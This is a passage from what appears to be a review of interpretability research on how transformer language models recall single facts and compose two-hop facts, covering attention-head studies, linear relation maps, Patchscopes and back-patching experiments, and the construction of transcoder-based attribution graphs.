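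Relation heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a list of sports or countries, raising the correct one little more than the others. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs from a prompt about a different subject, average performance did not drop, so these heads seem to depend very little on the subject. MLP layers at the final position have a similar effect on an even wider range of answers.

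Mixed heads draw on both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. For the Michael Jordan prompt, head 15 in layer 22 added 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject's tokens. It added another 1.03 to "basketball" and 1.08 to "games" from the relation's tokens. In total, it added 1.43 to "basketball" and 1.35 to "games". The relation's tokens already contributed more to "basketball" than to other sports, probably because they had picked up information about Jordan in earlier layers.

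A simplified example shows how such contributions lead to a clear answer. The logits below are invented. The prompt is "Italy has the capital city of", and the table includes only subject heads and relation heads:

| Token | Subject heads | Relation heads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Italian | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| pasta | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Paris | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Madrid | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

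Subject heads alone would produce "Italian" and relation heads alone would produce "Paris", but only Rome gets support from both. If these five tokens were the whole vocabulary, the softmax would give Rome a probability of 30% from the first column and 25% from the second, but 59% from the sum. If mixed heads and MLP layers contributed the same amounts again, Rome would reach 88%. Because the softmax exaggerates differences, supporting some wrong answers does little harm. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this as one reason training might favour such a mechanism. Another is that several simple circuits may be easier to learn than one long chain of steps.

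Both kinds of wrong answer also appear in the real model's output. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" ranked highest among the tokens checked, followed by "Albania" (the wrong country) and "Rome" (linked to the Colosseum, but not a country).

All four groups matter. Leaving out several components that suppress the answer, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit across the dataset, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the model's loss rose. They left the components' indirect effects in place, since other heads tend to compensate for ordinary ablations. The results for four of the relations were:

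| Prompt ends in | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The balance varies between relations. Relation heads matter a lot for countries and hardly at all for macronutrients. Removing them can do a lot of damage even though they barely distinguish Italy from France, because they raise both above the tens of thousands of tokens that aren't countries. An experiment that only compares the logits of two candidate answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", misses this contribution because it cancels out. Chughtai and colleagues think earlier circuit studies overlooked part of the computation for this reason.

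Their evidence is also limited by a small dataset that consists mostly of clear-cut categories such as sports and countries. They also found that Pythia 6.9B works somewhat differently. One of its relation heads raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When they blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised the same sports for everyone. So in the larger model, facts about the subject also pass through the relation's tokens, and a knockout experiment that blocks only the direct path from the subject would miss this.

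Additive recall could give a model a shortcut for answering two-hop questions. In the Dallas prompt, heads that attend to "Dallas" could raise the logits of Texan cities, while heads that attend to "capital" could raise those of capitals. "Austin" belongs to both sets, so it could get the highest logit even if the model never represented Texas as an intermediate answer. Chughtai and colleagues raise this possibility for prompts like "The largest church in the world is located in the city of", but do not test it.

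### Relations as linear maps

Another way to study extraction is to ignore the individual heads and ask how complicated the whole step from subject to attribute is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treated everything between the subject's hidden state s in an intermediate layer and the last hidden state before the output as a single function F. For each relation r, they tested whether a matrix and a constant vector can approximate this function:

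F(s, r) ≈ β · W_r · s + b_r

W_r is computed without training, by averaging the Jacobian of F over eight example subjects. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in s affect the output. The vector b_r is the average of the remainder, F(s, r) − W_r · s. The factor β, which is above 1, corrects for the derivatives' tendency to underestimate how much the output changes.

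The approximation is faithful if its top token matches the model's own prediction for new subjects. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and for 48% of the relations they found a map that worked for most subjects. Other relations failed completely. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although the model correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. They suspect that relations whose answers are people or companies have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly. The test checks only the first token of an answer, which makes some relations look easier than they are.

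A good approximation could still differ from what the model does, so Hernandez and colleagues also ran the maps backwards. GPT-J associates Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. The inverse of W_r gives the change to Davis's hidden state that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar":

Δs = W_r⁻¹ · (o_guitar − o_trumpet)

where each o is the final hidden state for that answer. They then added Δs to the hidden state and checked whether the model switched its answer. Across relations, the success rate of such edits rose closely in line with faithfulness (a correlation of 0.84). Where the linear maps are faithful, the model therefore appears to use the information they read.

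The maps can also recover attributes that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote nearly 12,000 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the fact. GPT-J's top answer was correct in only 2% of cases. The linear map, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54%. So in many of these cases, the error arises after enrichment.

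The split between relations also appears in newer models. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a faithfulness of 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo-3-7B. A score that doesn't use the relation predicted much of this variation. It measures how highly the model's answer ranks in a readout based on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and it correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations. A relation may therefore look linear mainly because the model strongly associates its answers with the subject.

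The linear formula adds two terms that resemble the two kinds of heads. The vector b_r is the same for every subject, like the output of a relation head, while the term β · W_r · s varies with the subject. Replacing W_r with the matrix for another relation shouldn't work if W_r picks out only the requested attribute, but should matter little if it carries over many attributes at once.

Rohweder and colleagues made this swap for 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. Combining b_r for "capital" with the subject term for "largest city" gave 12 correct capitals, as many as the original "capital" map. Using b_r alone gave none. The reverse combination gave 8 correct largest cities, compared with 12 for the original map. For 24 athletes, swapping the subject terms for "sport" and "position" gave 21 correct answers for each relation, while the original maps gave 22 for sport and 19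 for position.

This looks a lot like additive recall. However, the swap tests an approximation of the model that got only 12 of the 22 capitals right before the swap, while the model itself got all 22 right. "Capital" and "largest city" are also similar relations, so a matrix that carries over a country's well-known cities would work for both and could still leave out the currency.

### Selection or addition

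Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For example, when GPT-2 XL can't read the relation, its extraction rate falls from 68% to 32%. On the selective account, this happens because the heads that read the subject no longer receive a signal about which attribute to extract. On the additive account, those heads work as before, but the relation heads no longer add their support, so the correct answer ranks first less often. The order in which information arrives fits the selective account slightly better, because that account requires the relation to reach the final position before heads there read the subject, while addition works in any order.

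The accounts disagree about what happens when the relation changes and the subject stays the same. Suppose the invented Italy prompt asked for the currency. On the selective account, the subject heads would contribute less to "Rome" and more to "euro". On the additive account, they would still contribute 2.0 to "Rome", and only the relation heads' contributions would change.

Chughtai and colleagues compared how subject heads attend to Michael Jordan's name under different relations. Some heads attended to it strongly whatever the relation, and others varied in no interpretable way. They found only a handful of cases, all involving countries, where attention to a subject depended on the relation in a way that made sense, so the results favour addition as the explanation for how the model selects an attribute.

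Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They changed either the relation or the year and measured how attention to the subject's last token was distributed across heads. Changing the relation shifted this distribution far more than changing the year did. They also report that the heads most sensitive to the relation contribute causally to the correct answer.

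But changing the year is a weak control. The relation includes the final token, where heads compute their queries, so replacing the relation will almost certainly alter attention more than changing the year, which appears early in the prompt. Also, a change in which heads read the subject doesn't show which attributes those heads copy.

The two accounts may also be extremes of the same process. A head's contribution is its attention weight times the content it copies. If the relation raises a head's weight on the subject from 0.1 to 0.9, that head contributes nine times as much, but its output is still added to the other heads' outputs. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that full selection is possible in principle by constructing a transformer that gives every relation a binary number and uses one layer per digit to delete the stored answers whose number doesn't match.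 With eight relations, three layers leave only the requested answer. The construction doesn't show that training produces such a network.

A more direct test would change only the queries, the vectors at the final position that determine which positions the heads attend to. If heads that read "Italy" were given the queries from a prompt about its currency, their support should move from "Rome" to "euro" under selection, but barely change under strict addition. Running this test on models of several sizes would also show whether larger ones are more selective, as the exception in Pythia 6.9B might suggest.

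A third possibility is that selection happens during enrichment, when the relevant context comes before the subject. In most of these prompts the relation follows the subject, so the subject's hidden state can't depend on it. In Niwa and colleagues' prompts, however, the year comes first. When they copied the hidden state at the subject's last token from a run with one year into a run with another, the answer for the first year gained support, the answer for the second lost it, and answers for other years barely changed. Enrichment can therefore be selective. In the Dallas prompt, both relations come before the city, so some of the selection could already happen at "Dallas", before any head carries information to the final position.

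## Looking for the intermediate fact in hidden states

If a model answers a two-hop question by running the single-fact mechanism twice, the bridge entity should appear inside the network before the answer does. Since 2024, several groups have searched hidden states for this entity and often found it, but they have had more difficulty showing that the model uses it to reach the answer.

### The sequential hypothesis

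In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the description of the bridge entity ends at "Imagine", and the model has to produce the answer at "is". The sequential hypothesis divides the work between groups of layers:

1. In the early layers, the model works out at "Imagine" that the performer is John Lennon. The hidden state there can draw on "performer of", because those words come earlier.
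2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry information about Lennon to "is".
3. In the later layers, the model looks up his spouse at "is" and arrives at Yoko Ono.

Liu and colleagues, who dispute this hypothesis, write it as a chain of functions. For two hops, the chain is e1 = F1(e0, r1) and e2 = F2(e1, r2). A separate group of layers computes each function, and the group for F1 comes first.

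Step 3 is also harder than ordinary single-fact recall. When a prompt contains the name "John Lennon", the MLP layers can start enriching it right away. The two-hop query never contains the name, so the second lookup has to start after the early layers have run, using information that attention copied to the position of an unrelated word.

### Entity recall and consistency

Yang and colleagues tested each hop separately. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 pairs of prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each pair has a two-hop prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named", and the matching one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named". The pairs cover 52 types of composition, and the largest type (the birth city of a novel's author) makes up only 7.4% of the data. They tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

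For the first hop, they defined an internal entity recall score. It applies the logit lens at the last token of the description, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'":

EntRec(ℓ) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x(ℓ)) · W_U), read off at the first token of the bridge entity

This is the log probability of "Stevie" as the next token if the model stopped after layer ℓ. Yang and colleagues compared it with the score for a prompt that doesn't describe Stevie Wonder. They changed either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). Changing the relation is the stricter test, because the song title alone might lead the model to recall its singer. The first hop counts as successful if the original prompt gets the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

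For the second hop, they measured how closely the model's output on the two-hop prompt, p₂, matches its output on the one-hop prompt, p₁:

CnstScore = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the other. They nudged the hidden state x in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, to x + α∇EntRec(x), and checked whether consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. If it does, recalling "Stevie Wonder" more strongly makes the model treat the two-hop prompt more like a question about Stevie Wonder. The test works even if the model is wrong about his mother, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other.

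The table gives the success rate in the best layer. Chance is 50% in every row.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is therefore substantial and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is moderate and doesn't grow. These are averages, and results vary widely by question type. In the 70B model, the first hop succeeded more than 80% of the time for 38 of the 52 types when the relation changed, but the second hop did so for only 5. For example, questions asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem passed 80% on both hops at every model size.

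Part of the difference in scaling could come from how the two scores are defined. The recall score checks for the true bridge entity, so a model that knows more singers will do better on it, but that knowledge does not count toward the consistency score.

The first-hop numbers also need careful interpretation. The 71% comes from layer 31 of the 7B model, which is the last layer because Yang and colleagues count from zero. No other position can read the last layer's output, so this hidden state can't have helped produce the answer. The 71% mainly reflects that "Stevie" is a more likely next word after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'".

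When the song was changed, both hops succeeded together for at most 46% of prompts in the 7B model, against a chance level of 25%. But the separate success rates multiply to 0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45, so the hops succeeded together about as often as they would if they were independent. The second-hop test also records only the direction of the change, so a tiny rise in consistency counts as much as a large one. However, Yang and colleagues changed only one layer at a time and followed one possible pathway, and they suggest that their results could be a lower bound.

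### Where the two entities become readable

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where the sequential hypothesis places the first hop, so Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes. They collected 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer with part of the query missing. For each model, they then sampled 172 to 656 of the remaining queries where the model answered both the full question and the first hop correctly.

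They copied the hidden state from each layer into every layer of a run on the prompt that lists names with short definitions, and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation named the bridge entity, they counted the state as encoding it. The table shows the average layer at which an entity first became readable and the share of queries in which it became readable at any layer.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at the end of the first hop | Bridge entity at the last token | Answer at the last token |
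|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In all six models, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the first hop before the answer became readable at the last token, as the hypothesis predicts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens and reports a similar sequence, with layer 5 as the transition between the hops.

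The middle column fits less well. In three of the six models, the bridge entity became readable at the last token only after the answer did. If the model first received "John Lennon" at "is" and then looked up his spouse there, the bridge entity should become readable first. The averages come from different sets of queries, so a gap of one layer means little, but in LLaMA 3 70B the gap is 4.5 layers. Perhaps the heads copy enough information about Lennon for the lookup but not enough for Patchscopes to decode his name, or perhaps part of the second lookup happens before the heads copy the information from "Imagine".

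Some of the early readings at "Imagine" could come from the Patchscopes run rather than the original run, because a good definition of the song mentions John Lennon.

Biran and colleagues tested whether information travels from "Imagine" to "is" by blocking attention between the two positions in seven neighbouring layers at a time. They also used two methods to read the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of the three methods detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered queries. The detected transfer occurred on average between layers 10 and 15 in the five smaller models and at layer 29 in the 70B model. We can't tell from the combined figure how often blocking attention changed the answer. Blocking also can't distinguish the sequential route from a shortcut, because a model that has memorised a link between the song and Yoko Ono would also need to move information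 out of "Imagine".

The last position provides better evidence for a second lookup. In all six models, MLP outputs there ranked the final answer first more often than attention outputs did. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, MLP outputs did so for 69% of correct queries and attention outputs for 29%. Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where attention usually supplied the attribute. This suggests that later MLP layers have a larger role in retrieving the answer in two-hop queries than in single-fact queries, although the two studies used different models.

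### Back-patching and depth

Biran and colleagues also looked at failures, where the model can recall both facts but doesn't combine them. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable later in failures (layer 11.9) than in successes (layer 8.9), but the transfer to the last token came earlier in failures (layer 7.5) than in successes (layer 10.2). Attention seems to collect the information before it is ready.

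This pattern doesn't hold in LLaMA 2 13B, where the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. The criteria for the two groups also differ. Blocking attention had to make the answer wrong in successes but only had to change the output in failures, which makes early detection more likely in failures.

Back-patching tests more directly whether a model runs out of layers. It has three steps:

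1. Run the query and save the hidden state at one position after a later layer, for example layer 20.
2. Run the same query again and overwrite the hidden state at that position after an earlier layer, for example layer 8, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and generate an answer.

In this example, layers 9 to 20 process the state a second time. The method changes no weights and adds no information from outside the query, so it only gives the model more processing.

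Back-patching at the end of the first hop could correct 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model, and back-patching at the last token could correct 36% to 62%. In the LLaMA models, the rate was higher at the last token. In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches at the last token mostly copied a state from the upper layers into the lower ones. This would be expected if information about the bridge entity reaches the last token too late for the model to use facts stored only in the lower layers.

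Adding layers doesn't seem to solve this problem by itself. LLaMA 3 70B has 80 layers but didn't resolve the bridge entity until layer 27, and back-patching could repair 57% to 58% of its failures, compared with 39% to 47% for the 8B model.

This comparison is uneven, though, because an 80-layer model offers 3,160 pairs of layers to try and a 32-layer model only 496. The lenient criterion also explains why back-patching "preserved" 100% of the answers that were already correct, since one harmless pair is enough to count as success. Measuring how often some pair produces a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of a different musician, would give a rough idea of how many repairs are luck.

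The division between early layers that hold the facts and late layers that lack them may also be too simple. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that a subject's hidden state must pass through for the model to recall a fact. Most layers were unnecessary, and for "Angela Merkel" two different sets, both with gaps between layers, worked equally well. If a bridge entity misses some of the layers involved in a lookup, the model might still recall the fact through other layers.

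### Longer chains

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) created a dataset with chains of up to four facts. They sampled the chains from Wikidata, using 37 relations and common entities, and dropped any chain with a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall. ChatGPT then wrote three questions for each chain. One question is about the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. To answer it, a model has to get from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, then to Pixar and then to Emeryville. The main part of the dataset has 4,879 two-hop, 2,535 three-hop and 1,804 four-hop instances.

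MQuAKE is designed to test knowledge editing, so each instance also includes false facts to insert, such as that James Watt created WALL-E. After ROME inserted such facts into GPT-J, the model recalled every fact in the new chain 84.6% of the time but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 40.5% of the original questions before editing.

The sequential hypothesis offers one explanation. ROME changes how a single, fairly early layer responds to a name in the prompt. If the edited fact belongs to a later hop, its subject isn't in the prompt, and by the time the model has identified that subject, the edited layer has already run. But a model that relies on shortcuts would fail in the same way, since the edit doesn't change the model's direct link between WALL-E and Emeryville.

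Liu and colleagues used the original questions to test whether entities become readable in the order of the hops. (This avoids a known flaw in the dataset. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits from other instances spoil the answers to 998 questions in a subset of 3,000.) They kept the questions for which a model answered both the full chain and every single fact correctly, 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3 8B, and applied the same Patchscopes procedure as Biran and colleagues. The table shows the average first readable layer:

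| Model and query | First bridge entity at the subject | Final answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, the answer comes before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The comparison is fair in principle, even though it involves two positions, because the state at the last token after layer 4 can only contain information from other positions as they were after layer 3 or earlier. If the bridge entity really doesn't exist until layer 5 or 6, the answer at layer 4 can't have come from it.

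At the last token alone, the entities in Llama 3's four-hop queries became readable in reverse order: the first bridge entity at layer 19.4, the second at 13.2, the third at 6.1 and the answer at 4.2. This is less of a problem for the sequential hypothesis, because the model could carry out the earlier steps at other token positions.

### The recall-and-extract alternative

Liu and colleagues explain the early answers by extending the account of single-fact recall. In their view, shallow MLP layers recall a wide range of knowledge with varying probability, and deeper attention layers extract the part that answers the question. Recall is "vertical" when successive layers add knowledge at the same token, and "horizontal" when the words read so far make later parts of the chain available directly. For example, a question that mentions WALL-E, an employer and a headquarters might lead the model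 to recall Emeryville before it identifies the creator.

They describe the outcome as a sum over paths. Leaving out all but two of these gives

P(answer) ≈ P(hop path) · P(e1 | e0, r1) · … · P(en | en−1, rn) + P(direct path) · P(answer | direct path)

Direct recall should matter more in longer chains, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the hop path and the direct path each have a probability of 0.5, each hop succeeds 80% of the time, and direct recall is right 30% of the time. With two hops, the hop path contributes 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to the probability of a correct answer, and the direct path contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, about a third of the total. With four hops, the hop path contributes only 0.20, so the direct path's 0.15 is over 40% of the total.

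A model can recall the answer directly only if it has learned a connection between the start and the end of the chain. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) point to training text that contains both entities as one source of such connections. The text may mention "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together many times without ever stating which country hosted the Olympics in the year she was born.

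The alternative can also explain the earlier experiments, so neither experiment can distinguish between the two accounts. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works because it strengthens recall in the shallow layers, and that blocking attention weakens recall at the last token.

### How reliable the early answers are

The case for layer-order inversion depends heavily on readings from the first few layers, which are noisy. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text from shallow layers, including common names, such as countries and cities, that happen to match an entity in the chain. The procedure also generates many texts, which makes accidental matches more likely. Each hidden state in Llama 3 8B yields 96 texts (three continuations for each of 32 insertion layers), so about 400 have accumulated by layer 4. If the final answers of long chains are common names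 more often than the bridge entities are, they will tend to appear first by accident.

The three-hop results suggest that something like this happens. At the subject token in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 2.6 on average, before the subject's own name at 5.3. It's hard to see how a model could reach the end of a three-step chain from a name it hasn't yet processed. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of continuations least similar to each query, the average for the final answer moved from 2.6 to 6.8.

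The same filter shrinks the inversion on four-hop queries from 1.4 layers to 0.8, and a version applied across the whole dataset shrinks it to 0.2. In GPT-J, the final answer comes after the first bridge entity at every chain length, with or without a filter. The evidence for an inversion between these two averages therefore comes from one model at one chain length.

Liu and colleagues report no inversion in two-hop queries, which is true of the averages but not of every query. Among the 258 two-hop queries in Llama 3 where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37%. The share was 46% for three hops and 70% for four. If both readings were pure noise and equally likely to occur, each would come first about half the time, apart from ties. The two-hop share is below half and the four-hop share is above it, so the trend with chain length is probably real, though common names could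 still be the cause. The 70% comes from only 116 of the 275 four-hop queries, because Patchscopes missed at least one of the entities in the others.

An answer that is readable early might also have no effect on the output. To check this, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject, copied hidden states from the noisy run into a clean one, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, copying early states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than copying states at the subject, and this effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, copying states at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than copying them at the subject.

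This weakens the main example. In Llama 3, the answer appears before the first bridge entity, but the early last-token states matter little. Those states matter more in GPT-J, but there, on average, the answer doesn't appear before the first bridge entity. Even in GPT-J, the experiment doesn't prove that the answer itself matters, because replacing a state with a noisy one removes everything the original state contained about the subject.

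*Relation Before Entity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single facts, between the point where information is available and the point where it controls the output. At the last token, the relation begins to control the output in the middle layers, but the entity the question is about does so only in late layers. If that also holds for chains, an answer readable at layer 4 would not control the output until much later layers.

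### Swapping the bridge entity

A better test changes the bridge entity inside the network without changing the prompt. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) did this in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the Dallas prompt and others of the same form. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 questions about cities elsewhere, for which the bridge entity is a country.

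The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both convert hidden states into words, but the Jacobian lens first estimates how a hidden state will affect the output, using the average derivatives of the layers above. At the city's token, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the correct state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Because the choice of lens can shift the layer where an entity "first appears" by 15 layers, it is risky to conclude much from a gap of one or two layers between positions.

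To replace Texas with California in a hidden state h, they used

h′ = h − (h · d_Texas) d_Texas + s |h · d_Texas| d_California

where each d is the direction that the lens associates with a word. The second term removes the Texas component, and the third adds a California component s times as large (here s = 4). With directions from the Jacobian lens, this swap at the city's token made the model name the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. For countries the rate was 98%. Random edits never worked, and swapping the city's own direction (Dallas for Oakland) succeeded less often, in 65% and 85% of pairs.

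In the country questions, changing the country almost always changed the answer, which suggests that the model used the country to find the capital. The order of readings is misleading here because it looks like a shortcut from city to capital: at the last token, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of the questions. A direct route could still exist alongside the route through the country, because a swap at four times the original strength might overpower it.

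Zahedi and colleagues also found a place where the bridge entity is readable but apparently unused. In the Dallas prompt, "Texas" appears at the last token from layer 23, three layers before "Austin", which matches step 3 of the sequential hypothesis. But swapping the state there gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs, and in the Dallas example the model output "California". They conclude that the model computes the capital from the information at the city's token. If so, Gemma uses the bridge entity, but the second lookup doesn't start where the hypothesis puts it. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, however, because the lens direction may not match how the model encodes the state at that position.

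Gemma's mistakes also suggest that the two hops are separate steps. Most of its wrong answers either repeat the city or stop at the bridge entity, as in "Florida" for Tampa and "Switzerland" for Zurich.

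## How an attribution graph is computed

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to decide which bridge entity to look for before they could search hidden states for it or swap it for another, so they would miss any step they hadn't thought of. Attribution graphs don't require that choice. A graph lists the internal patterns that contributed most to the output on one prompt, and researchers then work out what each pattern responds to. They can therefore discover a pattern that responds to Texas without having looked for one. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes the graphs as a source of hypotheses that more targeted experiments must then test.

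### From neurons to transcoders

Single neurons make poor building blocks for such a graph because many of them respond to unrelated things, like the baseball neuron that also responded to "External Links". One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity with a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

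The older type of such a network, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds a vector from the model using a few features. This shows what the model represents at one point, but not how an MLP layer gets from its input to its output. Following a feature through the layer would mean tracking a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the result might hold for only one prompt. For example, an experiment could show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too.

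Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder receives the same input x as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly it responds to x, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the output. This is the key-value form of an ordinary MLP layer, only wider and with far fewer active units. Training minimises

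‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term measures the error and the second adds up the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

When transcoders replace the MLP layers, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature at the same token is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so the dot product describes the connection between the two features on any input.

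Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

Readable features may still not be the ones the model uses. Nobody knows the true features of a normal language model, so *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP layers add up a few known vectors by design. The transcoder's vectors had a 53% higher average cosine similarity to the true vectors than the autoencoder's did. However, a transcoder assumes this kind of sparse sum, so it may do worse on an ordinary MLP layer.

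### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. If every layer has its own transcoder, this appears in the graph as a long chain of nearly identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built this way contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features.

To shorten such chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The activations at layer ℓ are

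a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

JumpReLU outputs zero for any value below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The reconstruction of the layer's MLP output is then

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

A feature at layer 3 has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

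For the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at layer 1 and reduced the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the cross-layer transcoder may skip steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph is easier to read but omits this interaction, which makes it less accurate if the interaction happens in the model.

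For two-hop questions, a cross-layer feature that responds to a city could in principle learn to write the state's capital directly into a late layer, even if the model itself identifies the state first. A direct edge from city to capital is therefore weak evidence that the model skips the state, unless an experiment on the model confirms it.

### A replacement model for one prompt

The next step is to run the model with every MLP output replaced by its reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, which are probably easier to match. Barez and colleagues call 18 layers relatively small. Results also depend on the prompts.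 *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Reconstruction errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they can accumulate. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it.
2. They hold the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each position) at their recorded values.
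3. They do the same with the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to keep their size under control.
4. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), as a constant.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because the constants would make it exact even if every feature were useless. The procedure makes everything in the model linear except the features' thresholds, so we can calculate exactly how much one feature influences another.

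### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the input vectors of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors from step 4, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. A feature that is active at three positions appears as three nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

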